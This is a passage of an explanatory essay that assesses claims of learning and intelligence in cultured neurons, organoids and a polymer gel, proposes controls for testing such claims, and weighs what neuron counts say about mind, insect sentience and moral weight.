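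The lamprey tissue that steered a robot in 2000 may have come closer to flexible behaviour. According to *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008), the experimenters changed the sensitivity of the sensors on one side of the robot, and the tissue tended to compensate for the imbalance. Nobody had given it a goal or any training pulses. But the tissue was a piece of brainstem that had developed inside an animal, so it already had working circuits, which a layer of separated cells lacks.

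### What else could have done the work?

The encoder and the decoder can each raise the score, or contain most of the solution before the tissue does anything. So can the trainer, the person or program that chooses when to deliver feedback and often which electrodes to use. The *attribution problem* is working out how much of the performance comes from the tissue.

Some engineers deliberately put nearly all the learning outside the tissue. In *reservoir computing*, they send a signal into a complicated physical system, called the reservoir, measure its state at many points, and train only the software that reads those measurements. The reservoir needn't be alive. *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory when embodied in a simulated game* (Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers analysed images with ripples in water and built logic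 gates from chemical reactors.

The software usually computes a weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the measurements, such as spike counts at n electrodes, and y is the answer. Training sets only the weights w and does not change the reservoir.

A small example shows why the reservoir is useful anyway. Two electrodes provide inputs a and b, each 1 for a pulse and 0 for none, and the answer should be 1 if exactly one electrode delivers a pulse and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of a and b works, because each weight would have to be 1 to get the single pulses right, and two pulses together would then give 2. But suppose a neuron near both electrodes has a threshold too high for one pulse to reach, so its output c is 1 only when both pulses arrive together. Then a + b − 2c gives the right answer in all four cases.

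The neuron's threshold did not change during the task. All the learning went into choosing the weights 1, 1 and −2. The sum fails without c, which the tissue supplies, but the tissue does this by responding rather than learning. Neurons also keep a brief trace of recent input, as a bucket of water does, and this helps with signals that unfold over time, such as speech.

Schottlender and colleagues restrict their definition of synthetic biological intelligence to closed-loop systems, which excludes open-loop reservoir computing. This restriction is sensible, but a closed loop doesn't solve the attribution problem by itself.

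### The same decoder, with and without the tissue

One check is to give the decoder the raw input and see how well it does without any neurons. In an example with invented numbers, a culture receives pulses that represent one of four textures, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The team trains one decoder to identify the texture from the culture's spikes and a second copy to identify it from the pulses themselves.

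| What the decoder reads | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| The raw pulses, without tissue | 88% |
| The tissue's responses on day 1 | 80% |
| The tissue's responses on day 10, with a retrained decoder | 87% |
| The tissue's responses on day 10, with the decoder from day 1 | 79% |
| Recordings after a drug has stopped the neurons firing | 25% |

This culture has shown only that it responds to stimulation, though a company could truthfully announce that its living neurons identified textures with 87% accuracy, up from 80% nine days earlier. The decoder scores 88% without the neurons, so they aren't adding anything it can use. The improvement also disappears when the decoder is kept as it was on day 1, so it most likely came from retraining. The last row does show that the spikes carry the signal and that the decoder isn't picking up stray electricity from the stimulation.

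A different result would suggest that the tissue itself had learned. Suppose the decoder from day 1 scored 86% on day 10 in cultures that had received feedback on their own answers, and 79% in cultures that had received the same pulses at unrelated times. It would be hard to attribute that seven-point difference to the decoder, which hadn't changed. A gain with a frozen decoder is good evidence of learning, but the lack of one doesn't rule learning out, because cells move and connections drift, which usually makes an old decoder less accurate.

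There is a mathematical limit on what tissue can do in an arrangement like this. If T is the texture, S the stimulation and R the tissue's response, and the texture affects the tissue only through the stimulation, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the texture than the pulses did. The tissue can help only by rearranging the information into a form that a simple decoder can use, as the neuron with output c did.

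Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) ran almost exactly this comparison in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across 26 raised Braille letters, ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and turned the activity in each into a train of pulses for one of eight electrodes under a human forebrain organoid. The Bristol team operated FinalSpark's organoids over the internet. A support vector machine, a standard program that learns boundaries between categories, then identified the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode.

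With one organoid at a time, the program was right 59%, 62% and 67% of the time, against about 4% for guessing. With three organoids, it reached 83%. Each of the three unconnected organoids received the same pulses, and software joined their spike counts into one list of 24 numbers. The same kind of program reached 82% when the team gave it the pulses themselves instead of the spike counts.

So the pulses contained nearly everything needed to tell the letters apart before they reached a neuron, and sending them through a single organoid lost much of it. Liu and colleagues argue that the tissue is useful because it tolerates noise. When they corrupted half the channels, accuracy with the three organoids was 68% to 83%, depending on the kind of noise, while accuracy on the raw pulses fell to between 55% and 67%. But for the organoids they added the noise to the spike counts after recording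 them, so no organoid ever received a noisy signal. Three organoids also provide three readings of every letter, so a fairer comparison would be with a program given three separately corrupted copies of the pulses.

The paper is peer-reviewed and accurately describes itself as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of learning. Its phrase "neural organoids can robustly classify tactile patterns" therefore overstates what the organoids did. They responded to the patterns, and the support vector machine classified them.

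### A gel that got better at Pong

Strong and colleagues at the University of Reading showed how much an encoder and a decoder can do with a material without cells. In a peer-reviewed experiment, they connected Pong to polyacrylamide, a soft, water-filled polymer gel.

The gel contains ions, which an electric field pulls towards the electrodes. When the field is switched off, the ions drift back much more slowly. The gel therefore conducts electricity better in spots that the electrodes have stimulated repeatedly, which leaves a blurred record of past stimulation. In a preliminary test, the current at one spot rose from 2.0 to 2.4 milliamperes during stimulation. When stimulation resumed after a pause, the current was still about 2.4 milliamperes.

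For the game, the team divided the court into six regions and applied 20 volts to the part of the gel that matched the ball's region. Three sensors measured the current at the top, middle and bottom of another part of the gel. Software drew a curve through the three readings and put the paddle where the curve peaked. The gel received no special signal after a hit or a miss.

Over 21 runs, the average rally grew from 4.3 hits to a peak of 5.1 after about 29 minutes. In the middle of the court, where play was worst, the hit rate rose from 50% to 60%. The team compared rallies from the first 14 minutes with those from a later window that included the peak and found a significant difference (p = 0.0004). The current then destroyed the gel by electrolysis.

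As controls, the team swapped the positions of the sensors (in a simulation based on the recorded data), scrambled which part of the gel each region of the court stimulated, and disconnected the stimulation. None of these versions improved significantly, and the one with swapped sensors got worse, so the gain depended on accurate information about the ball.

The encoder maps places on the court to places in the gel, and the decoder maps them back. As long as the gel keeps some trace of where the ball has been, the software will send the paddle to roughly the right areas, without the gel doing anything a person would call trying. Strong and colleagues themselves attribute the benefit of the gel's memory to the rule that converts current into paddle position. They had already proposed such gels as reservoirs in *Electroactive polymer gels as probabilistic reservoir automata for computation*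 (2022).

The gel reaches the "lasting change" rung of the ladder. Vincent Strong seems to agree, since he told Physics World that his team had shown memory and that the next step was to find out whether the gel was learning.

The gel shows that a system can improve in a closed loop, and stop improving when someone scrambles its input, without learning from its successes and failures. This doesn't refute the DishBrain experiment, mainly because the DishBrain cultures did better or worse depending on what followed a miss, and the gel had no such signal. The gel's rallies were longer, but its paddle covered a third of the wall and the game worked differently, so the scores aren't comparable.

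### Organoids that balance a pole

The best evidence for learning since DishBrain comes from a University of California, Santa Cruz study of mouse organoids, not human cells. UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in *Cell Reports*. The figures below come from the December 2024 preprint, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues.

The task was to push a simulated cart left and right to keep a pole hinged to it upright. A round ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. Success at this task is harder to fake than success at telling patterns apart, because the pole is unstable and a short lapse in control lets it fall.

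The team first recorded each organoid and stimulated its neurons one by one to find out which neurons made others fire. They then chose two neurons to receive the pole's angle, two whose firing would push the cart, and between five and twelve others as *training neurons*. While the pole was up, the organoid received only the angle. The team sent training pulses between rounds, and only when the average of the last five rounds had dropped below the average of the last twenty.

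The experiment had three conditions, usually run in 15-minute sessions with 45 minutes of rest. In one, the organoid got no training pulses. In another, it got pulses at five training neurons in random order. In the third, called "adaptive", a reinforcement-learning program tracked which pairs of training neurons had preceded improvements and stimulated the promising pairs more often. The team called a session proficient if the 90th percentile of its round lengths was above 20.5 seconds, a level that the best random controller reached only 1% of the time.

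| Training pulses | Sessions | Proficient sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every session | 141 | 45.4% |

The percentages for no training and random training amount to three sessions each. Adaptive training did much better, and in one organoid it repeatedly raised balancing times from about 10 seconds to more than 60. Robbins and colleagues also reconstructed how a proficient organoid's pushes depended on the angle. The pushes showed no clear pattern early in a session, but later followed a smooth curve centred on the upright position, as a working controller's should.

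This design answers part of the attribution problem well. The training neurons were separate from the neurons that controlled the cart, and the pulses stopped during play, so a longer balancing time requires some change in the tissue. But the program chose the pulses that produced the change, and it was also learning, using a record of which pulses had worked. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to the program's learning, even though the tissue changed. The university's announcement says that software "coached" the tissue, which is about right if coaching can include a contribution that large.

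Some of the success also came from the experimenters finding a circuit that was already suitable. If an organoid never kept the pole up for ten seconds in its first session, they picked different input and output neurons. The strength of the direct connections among the chosen neurons, measured before training, accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance between experiments.

The comparison between adaptive and random training is also confounded. Adaptive pulses went to two neurons and random ones to five, so the number of neurons may have mattered as well as how they were chosen. Replaying one organoid's adaptive pulses to another would settle this, but the study, like DishBrain, lacked that control. The 432 sessions came from only 16 organoids, so they are not 432 independent observations.

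Even so, the result is best described as improvement that depended on feedback, though the credit belongs to the organoid and the training program together. The organoid did not show retention, as its performance rose and fell over several hours without a clear trend. Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University, who studies learning in organoids, told Science News that short-term memory is "a very good step" towards the long-term memory that organoids still need to show.

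### Fast learners and company demonstrations

Some claims concern how quickly neurons learn. The best-known early example is Brainoware, a system described in a peer-reviewed paper in 2023, which used human brain organoids as the reservoir for recognising spoken Japanese vowels and predicting the output of a chaotic equation. Talavera and Ulmann report that on the prediction task, the organoids performed about as well after four passes through the training data as a conventional neural network, which needed 50 passes to overtake them. Talavera and Ulmann count this as a reduction of more than 90% in training time.

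This comparison favors the tissue because any reservoir computer trains quickly. It adjusts only the weights of its readout, while a conventional network adjusts all its connections. An organoid reservoir should instead be compared with a silicon or gel reservoir that has the same readout. Brainoware's accuracy also improved over training, which might mean that the tissue itself changed. Testing this would require checking whether accuracy still improves with the readout held fixed.

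A second claim of this kind concerns *sample efficiency*, or how much a system improves for a given amount of experience. Patel and colleagues, who include Kagan and another Cortical Labs researcher, contrast the large datasets that artificial networks need with the "pre-training" that evolution gives biological ones. They cite a peer-reviewed study by Khajehnejad and colleagues (2025). That study compared DishBrain's cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered artificial network learns by trial and error. The cultures did better at Pong when both were limited to the amount of play that fits into a real-time session.

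That may well be true, but the comparison allows only a short period of practice, which favours the cultures. Deep networks start from random weights and improve slowly, but they eventually play almost perfectly, and the cultures in DishBrain never came close to that. Other artificial learners are much faster. A small program with eight inputs and two possible moves would be a more telling comparison, because it needs very little practice to learn to move towards the ball. Since the comparison with deep networks reuses the DishBrain cultures, it doesn't move them up the ladder. It measures how fast they improved, but not whether the improvement lasts or carries over to anything else.

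In 2026, Cortical Labs presented cultures connected to the shooting game Doom and to a robot dog. These were company demonstrations, not peer-reviewed experiments. Doom is harder than Pong for a person, but it may be no harder for the neurons if software has already reduced the scene to pulses that mean "target on the left". If the decoder also learns during play, it may account for most of the performance. A video can't show how much the neurons contribute. Until there are scores from the same software with the neurons silenced, the demonstrations are evidence only that the neurons respond to stimulation.

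| Result | Tissue or material | Status | Highest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainoware (2023) | Human organoids | Peer-reviewed | Response; perhaps lasting change |
| Gel at Pong (2024) | No cells | Peer-reviewed | Lasting change |
| Pole balancing (2024 preprint, 2026 article) | Mouse organoids | Peer-reviewed | Feedback-dependent improvement, with a program that also learns |
| Comparison with deep reinforcement learning (2025) | Flat cultures | Peer-reviewed | Feedback-dependent improvement, carried over from DishBrain |
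| Braille letters (2026) | Human organoids | Peer-reviewed | Response |
| Doom and robot dog (2026) | Flat cultures | Company demonstrations | Response |

None of these experiments shows retention, transfer or flexible pursuit of a goal.

### Does a low rung deserve the word "intelligence"?

Biologists who study *basal cognition*, the abilities of cells and organisms without brains, would object to treating the lower part of the ladder as mere preparation. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, harmless substances they normally avoid, to reach food. The moulds crossed slowly at first, but over several days they came to cross as fast as moulds on a clean bridge. After two days away from the substance, they slowed down again. Slime moulds have no neurons, yet they showed habituation, one of the simplest forms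 of learning.

An older example is *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds. In 1906, the American zoologist Herbert Jennings described how it responded when he squirted an irritating powder at it. It first bent away. If the irritation continued, it reversed the beating of its hairs, then contracted into its tube, and finally let go and swam off. This looks a lot like reaching the same goal by different means.

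The argument from such cases is that intelligence comes in degrees and evolved gradually. Neurons made older abilities faster and let them work over longer distances. Anyone who says that intelligence starts at a particular point has to explain what was so different just below it. On this view, a culture that improves at Pong is slightly intelligent, and it would be odd to call it unintelligent only because it plays badly.

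I find the continuity convincing, since most biological abilities come in degrees. But it doesn't settle whether a particular degree of ability should be called intelligence, just as the fact that baldness comes in degrees doesn't make a man who has lost ten hairs bald.

The argument for reserving the word "intelligent" is that it stops being useful if it applies too widely. If lasting change is enough, then Strong and colleagues' gel is intelligent. So is the gel in *Programmable responsive hydrogels inspired by classical conditioning algorithm*, which was designed to respond to one stimulus after repeated pairing with another, like Pavlov's dogs. The paper claims only "apparent behaviours resembling associative learning". Requiring a task that looks more difficult wouldn't help to draw the line either, because a simulated network of four neurons can count.

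There is also a practical reason to be cautious about calling cultured neurons "intelligent". People who hear that human neurons in a dish are intelligent will expect more than a 53% hit rate, and some will expect a mind. The word could mislead both investors and ethics committees.

If intelligence requires coping with changed conditions, it is mostly the ability to pursue a goal flexibly, and improving with feedback is a small part of it. By that standard, *Stentor*, as Jennings described it, has a better claim to intelligence than any culture so far. People who disagree about whether a culture is intelligent could still accept the statement that it improved at Pong when it got feedback, and that statement can be checked.

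### A test protocol

A single study could include the controls that individual experiments have lacked. It could use 24 cultures from the same batches, in 12 pairs of the same age, and a task such as Pong or pole balancing.

1. Before recording anything, the team publishes one main score, such as the change in hits per hundred balls between the first and last five minutes. It also publishes its rules for excluding cultures and for choosing electrodes, because trying several layouts and keeping the best one can look like learning. Each culture counts once, however many sessions it plays.

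2. The encoder and decoder stay frozen. The team can tune them in a separate calibration session, but not after the test begins. If a program selects the training pulses, its choices are part of the result, and the team has to report what it learned as well as what the tissue did.

3. One culture in each pair receives feedback on its own play. Its partner plays the same game but receives a replay of the first culture's feedback. If feedback makes no difference, each culture has an even chance of improving more than its partner. The chance that the cultures with real feedback win in at least 10 of the 12 pairs is then (66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or about 1.9%.

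4. At the end, the team silences the tissue with tetrodotoxin, a pufferfish poison that blocks the channels neurons need for spikes. The score should fall to the level of random noise and recover when the drug washes out. If it doesn't fall, the software or stray electricity has been playing.

5. A non-neural substitute goes through the whole procedure with the same software. A gel would do, and so would the kidney cells that Kagan and colleagues used. A simulated reservoir with fixed random connections is worth adding, since it costs almost nothing. If the substitute improves as much as the neurons, the neurons aren't needed to explain the improvement.

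6. Cultures that pass then face the higher claims. For retention, they rest for a day and play their first minutes without feedback, next to untrained cultures of the same age. For transfer, they start a second task, and the team measures whether they learn it faster than beginners. For flexible pursuit of a goal, the team swaps "up" and "down" without warning and leaves the feedback rule alone. A culture that recovers once may only have relearned the game from nothing. One that recovers faster with each swap has learned something about the task.

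7. Another laboratory repeats the study with cells it has grown itself. Remote rental makes a first attempt cheap, but a team that rents the same machine from the same company will also inherit any hidden fault in it, so at least one replication should use different chips and newly written software.

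## How much does the number of neurons matter?

People use the size of a culture to argue both for and against the possibility that it could think or feel. Those who doubt it can point out that a CL1 has at most about 800,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Those who take it seriously can point to honeybees, which have only about a million neurons but can find their way home across several kilometres and learn to count to four. Size is much weaker evidence than either side supposes, because what neurons can do depends heavily on how they are connected and what they are connected to.

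### Neuron counts from worm to human

The surest way to count neurons is to trace every cell. White, Southgate and colleagues did this for a roundworm by cutting it into thin slices and following each nerve fibre through electron-microscope images. They found 302 neurons (*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, 1986). *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons for the adult fruit fly, and *Cognitive architecture of a mini-brain* (Menzel and Giurfa, 2001) gives 960,000 for the honeybee.

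Mammal brains are too big to trace, so researchers estimate how many neurons they contain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of turning a brain into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that came from neurons and counting them in a sample. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues used it in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (2009) and estimated that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, fewer than the 100 billion usually given in textbooks.

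The number of neurons on a CL1 is less fixed. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, told Frazis in *Living computers* that around 200,000 is typical and that the company can grow up to 800,000, or millions on an organoid. This range may explain why press reports give different numbers, and it means that 800,000 is high for an ordinary culture.

| System | Neurons | Source | Some of what it can do |
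|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | White and colleagues | Finds food by smell, avoids harmful chemicals, learns which smells go with food |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 | Dorkenwald and colleagues | Flies, courts, fights, remembers a smell that came with a shock |
| CL1 culture | 200,000 to 800,000 | Frazis | Responds to pulses; similar cultures got slightly better at Pong within a session |
| Honeybee | About 960,000 | Menzel and Giurfa | Navigates, tells nestmates where food is, counts to about four |
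| Large organoid | Up to a few million cells, not all of them neurons | Undark | Fires spontaneously and responds to pulses |
| Mouse | About 68 million, 14 million of them in the cortex | Herculano-Houzel | Learns mazes, cares for young, avoids places where it was hurt |
| Human | About 86 billion | Azevedo and colleagues | Talks about what it feels |

A CL1 has more neurons than a fruit fly and fewer than a honeybee, but it has demonstrated less ability than a roundworm, which can remember for hours what it has learned about a smell. The DishBrain cultures had about as many neurons as a honeybee but showed no reliable improvement from one day to the next.

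### Two arguments from the same number

The argument that a culture is too small to have a mind assumes that a mind requires some minimum number of neurons, and that this minimum is above 800,000. Some minimum surely exists. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, points out that pain seems to need at least a rough representation of the body in space, a way to register intensity and a connection to behaviour, all of which take neurons. But nobody knows how many. Only humans can tell anyone what they feel, and they have tens of billions of neurons, so their reports can't show how few would be enough.

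The argument from bees assumes that bees have minds, which is contested, and that a culture could do with its neurons what a bee does with a similar number. It fails on the second assumption. Bees show at most that a million neurons are enough when they are arranged as a bee's brain and connected to a bee's body. They don't show that a million neurons arranged differently would be enough.

Bees are still a good counterexample to the first argument. If they feel anything, the minimum for feeling can't be above a million neurons. That removes one reason for dismissing cultures but gives no reason to think that a culture feels. Someone who gives up the argument from small numbers should return to the view they held before hearing it rather than move to fifty-fifty.

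### How few neurons can look clever?

Lars Chittka, who studies bees at Queen Mary University of London, and Jeremy Niven of the University of Cambridge made the best-known case against judging animals by brain size in *Are bigger brains better?* (2009). They argued that large animals need large brains partly because bigger bodies need bigger neurons to carry signals over longer distances. They also argued that much of the remaining tissue repeats circuits that a small brain already has, which adds precision, detail and storage. They doubted that this repetition produces new kinds of behaviour, and suggested that the division of a brain into specialised parts and the connections between them may matter more.

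Extra brain tissue can still help within a species, even if brain size is a poor guide to how a bee's abilities compare with a mouse's. When Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger brains, the large-brained females did better at a task that required telling two numbers of symbols apart.

The most striking support for small circuits comes from a simulation. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) asked how small a circuit could reproduce the way bees count. They modelled experiments in which bees had to choose, for example, a card with two shapes over one with four. Bees fly over the shapes one at a time from a centimetre or two away, so they see only a small part of the card at once.

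The first of the four simulated neurons responds whenever the brightness under the bee changes. It feeds two memory neurons, one strongly and one weakly. The strongly driven one is close to its maximum after any recent change. The weakly driven one creeps up a little with each change, so its level records roughly how many shapes the bee has passed. The last neuron subtracts the second memory from the first:

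E = B − C

Here B is the memory of recent change, C is the running tally and E is the evaluation. The simulated bee leaves the card if E falls below about 0.8. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B stays at 1 and each shape adds 0.06 to C. E is 0.88 after two shapes and 0.82 after three, so the bee stays. After four shapes E is 0.76, so the bee leaves. The network has rejected a card with four shapes even though nothing in it represents the number four.

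This arrangement could tell numbers apart up to somewhere between four and six. It treated an empty card as less than one shape, and like real animals it did better when the two numbers were further apart. It also chose zero over two, which the real bees had failed to do. A later paper, *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, went further with just one neuron.

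Vasas and Chittka think a real bee probably uses more than four neurons to count, perhaps tens for the memories alone, because living neurons are noisy. They tuned the connections by hand, so the network never had to learn the task. Most importantly, the flight path simplifies the task by bringing items into view one at a time. An older model that takes in a whole picture at once needed 480 units plus 50 inputs to estimate numbers up to five. Even that is not many for an insect, as *Counting insects* notes that 500 extra neurons would hardly show up in the anatomy of a fruit fly's brain.

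These results show that a culture of 800,000 neurons is not too small to play Pong, since a far smaller network can do something that looks harder if its input arrives in a convenient form. In a neuron-on-chip system, the encoder puts the input in that form, as the bee's flight does for the bee. But four simulated neurons can compare numbers without any concept of number, and a culture can likewise hit a ball without knowing what a ball is, so success at such a task is weak evidence of a mind.

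### Do insects feel anything?

The argument from bees depends on the claim that bees have experiences. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that they do. They started from a proposal by the neuroscientist Björn Merker that the basic form of experience in vertebrates depends on the midbrain, a small region below the cortex. The midbrain combines information about the animal's surroundings, the position of its body and its needs into a single model of the animal moving through its environment. Merker had pointed to children born with almost no cortex who still smile, fuss and seem to enjoy company.

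Barron and Klein then argued that the insect brain does the same job with different structures. The central complex, in the middle of the brain, tracks where the insect is and which way it is facing, and works with other regions to select its next action. They concluded that if the midbrain's model is enough for experience in a vertebrate, the insect's version should be enough too.

Barron and Klein did not extend this to roundworms. A hungry ant goes back to where it found food before, while a hungry roundworm mostly just moves around more. They saw no sign that the worm has a model of itself in space. Insects have many more neurons than roundworms, but Barron and Klein based the distinction on what the nervous systems do.

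Critics disputed both steps. *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience or the origin of consciousness* (Key, Arlinghaus and Browman, 2016), a reply, disputed that the midbrain can produce experience without the cortex. This objection is serious because the children Merker described can't report what they feel and usually retain some cortical tissue. In *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), the insect physiologist Shelley Adamo pointed out that engineers can build robots that behave as if they were in pain, so behaviour alone doesn't establish that insects feel it. She also argued that insects are under strong evolutionary pressure to keep their brains small, and that circuits for felt pain may not have been useful enough to justify the extra neurons. This argument also relies on numbers, but it is better than the appeal to a minimum because it gives a reason why a small brain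 might lack feeling.

Later experiments have somewhat strengthened the case for insect experience. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered bees a choice between feeders, some heated to an unpleasant 55 °C. The bees mostly avoided the hot feeders when both kinds were equally sweet, but put up with the heat for sweeter sugar water. A reflex probably wouldn't vary with the sweetness of the food. A robot could make the same trade-off, so Adamo's point still applies, and insect experience is now plausible but not established.

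The comparison with insects gives little reason to think a culture is sentient, whether Barron and Klein or their critics are right. If the critics are right, bees are not an example of a mind with a million neurons. Barron and Klein argue that bees feel because their brains model a moving body in a place, but a flat culture has no body, central complex or midbrain. The comparison would support sentience in a culture only if someone showed that the culture had built such a model from the pulses it receives, which nobody has done.

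### The 69 billion neurons that a person can do without

The best evidence that a large number of neurons is not enough for consciousness comes from the human brain. Azevedo and colleagues found that about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The cortex, which most neuroscientists associate with conscious experience, has only about 16 billion.

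A few people are born without a cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes one of them, a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had learned to walk and talk years late, was unsteady on her feet and slurred her speech slightly. But she could describe her symptoms to her doctors, and nobody had any reason to doubt that she was conscious. Damage to much smaller areas of the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma.

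The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the neurons in a normal brain, yet it seems to make little difference to whether a person is conscious. Its wiring may explain this. Signals pass through the cerebellum mostly in one direction, in many small modules that work in parallel and interact little, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back and forth. According to integrated information theory, that difference is decisive, but one needn't accept any particular theory to see that having more neurons isn't enough by itself to produce consciousness.

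Even without a cerebellum, the woman would have had something like 17 billion neurons, about 20,000 times as many as a CL1, so her case is not evidence that a small number is enough. A cerebellum could also conceivably have experiences of its own but no way to report them, because other parts of the brain produce speech. Shriver discusses a general version of this idea in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, and notes that it conflicts with the usual practice in consciousness science, which relies on people's reports to separate conscious from unconscious processes. Rejecting that practice to argue that the cerebellum might be conscious would also mean giving up most of the evidence about which parts of the brain matter for consciousness.

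### What the number leaves out

A fruit fly has 139,000 neurons, and the culture in a CL1 may have nearly six times as many. Researchers have sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,000 types. Each type has its own shape and connects to particular partners, and the arrangement is much the same from one fly to the next. A flat culture has only a few kinds of cell, and each cell connects to whichever neighbours its fibres happen to reach. Activity then strengthens some of these connections, but only over weeks and with a few dozen channels of input, whereas the fly's brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

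Organoids have more variety, though still far less than a brain. In *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids* (Carroll, 2026), Pasca, a Stanford neuroscientist who builds organoids and assembloids, says a liver has perhaps 50 to 100 types of cell and a human brain close to 2,000. The brain also has roughly as many supporting cells as neurons. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told Undark that organoids are like parts of a building, such as a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper.

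The number of neurons is a crude measure even of computing power. Shriver lists several other things that determine how much a brain can process in a second: how many connections each neuron has, how far apart the cells are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these favour small brains, where signals have less distance to cover. Many neurons in large animals also do work that has nothing to do with thought or feeling, such as controlling a lot of muscle.

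A bee also gets far more sensory input than a culture. According to HotHardware, a CL1 has 59 inputs, up from eight in DishBrain. A worker bee has about 5,000 facets in each eye, plus antennae, taste organs and sensors in its joints. It also has a body with needs, so sugar is good for it and heat is bad. A culture needs glucose too, but the life-support system delivers it whatever the cells do, and nothing in a game of Pong is good or bad for them in the way hunger is bad for a bee.

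### Twenty chips are not one brain

In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners in Singapore showed visitors a rack of twenty CL1s. IO+ reported that the rack contains 16 million neurons, which is 800,000 per unit. *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore’s newest data centre needs to be fed*, in The Straits Times, gives a lower figure of at least 200,000 per unit, which would make the total at least 4 million. NUS Medicine's announcement gives no number.

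The rack doesn't belong in the table above, even though its sixteen million neurons would put it between a honeybee and a mouse, because it isn't one network. Neurons affect each other through synapses, directly or through a chain of other neurons, and nearly all the neurons in an animal's brain are connected in this way. In the rack, two neurons picked at random have only about a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a chip, and if they're on different chips, no chain of neurons connects them. According to ChannelLife, each CL1 works independently, with its own recording and life support. The rack's total is like the roughly 19 million neurons in twenty separate honeybees, which nobody would expect to add up to one larger animal.

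Software could connect the chips by turning spikes on one into pulses on the next, and a CL1 has ports that could be used for this. But the neurons on each chip, up to 800,000 of them, would receive all signals from other chips through 59 inputs. The two halves of a human brain communicate through a bundle of about 200 million fibres. When surgeons cut that bundle to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond to things that only it has seen, and philosophers still argue about whether the patient has one mind or two. There would be much less reason to consider a rack of chips joined by a few dozen channels a single system than to consider one of those patients a single system.

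The total neuron count is attractive partly because there is little else to report. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) notes that the partners published no benchmark and no figure for what the rack can accomplish. The Straits Times reports plans for up to 1,000 units. Even at 200,000 neurons each, that would be 200 million, close to the 220 million Shriver gives for a chicken. Headlines about a chicken-sized brain would be wrong for the same reason.

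However, adding up separate cultures does make sense when estimating how much suffering is possible. Building more of them doesn't make any one more likely to feel, but if a single culture could suffer, a thousand could contain a thousand sufferers.

### Neurons as a measure of moral weight

Some people have proposed using neuron counts to compare harms to different animals. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested this as "a very rough heuristic" in a draft of his book *What We Owe the Future*, and the blogger Scott Alexander used it to ask whether eating cows is better than eating chickens. They treat the count as a stand-in for whatever makes one creature's welfare matter more than another's, and don't claim that neurons are valuable in themselves.

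A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so weighting by neuron count makes a unit of chicken welfare worth 1/390 of a human unit. Shriver imagines a choice between raising the welfare of ten humans by two points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 10 × 2 = 20 points and the chickens gain 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390, or about 25.6, so the method favours helping the chickens. (Shriver's report gives 12.82 and favours the humans, apparently because it left out the factor of 2.) By the same method, one person would count for as much as about 107,500 CL1s.

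Shriver finds no convincing reason to believe in the multiplier. One argument is that more neurons mean more intelligence, which adds moral weight, but few people think a clever adult's toothache matters more than a child's. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person can remember that the pain will soon be over. Another argument is that more neurons make feelings more intense. Brain scans don't support this, since some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker area of cortex and others link greater pain with less tissue. A third is that each morally important ability needs a minimum number of neurons, so a higher count means more of these abilities. Shriver accepts the premise but replies that one can test for the abilities directly, and that bees have several that people had thought required a large brain.

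The cerebellum is a further problem for the method. Taken literally, counting neurons would give the woman in China about a fifth of an ordinary person's moral weight. It would also give an African elephant, which has about 257 billion neurons, the weight of three people, although nearly all of those neurons are in its cerebellum. Counting only neurons in the cortex would avoid both results, but it would give a bee no weight, and it requires assuming that the location of neurons matters more than their number.

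Shriver recommends using the neuron count as one factor among several in a combined score, and thinks that even using it alone would be better than ignoring animals altogether. That is reasonable for chickens, which very probably have some welfare to weigh. For a culture, the first question is whether there is any welfare at all. We can't answer that with a multiplier, because if a culture feels nothing, its welfare is zero whether or not we divide it by 107,500.

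### What a count can still do

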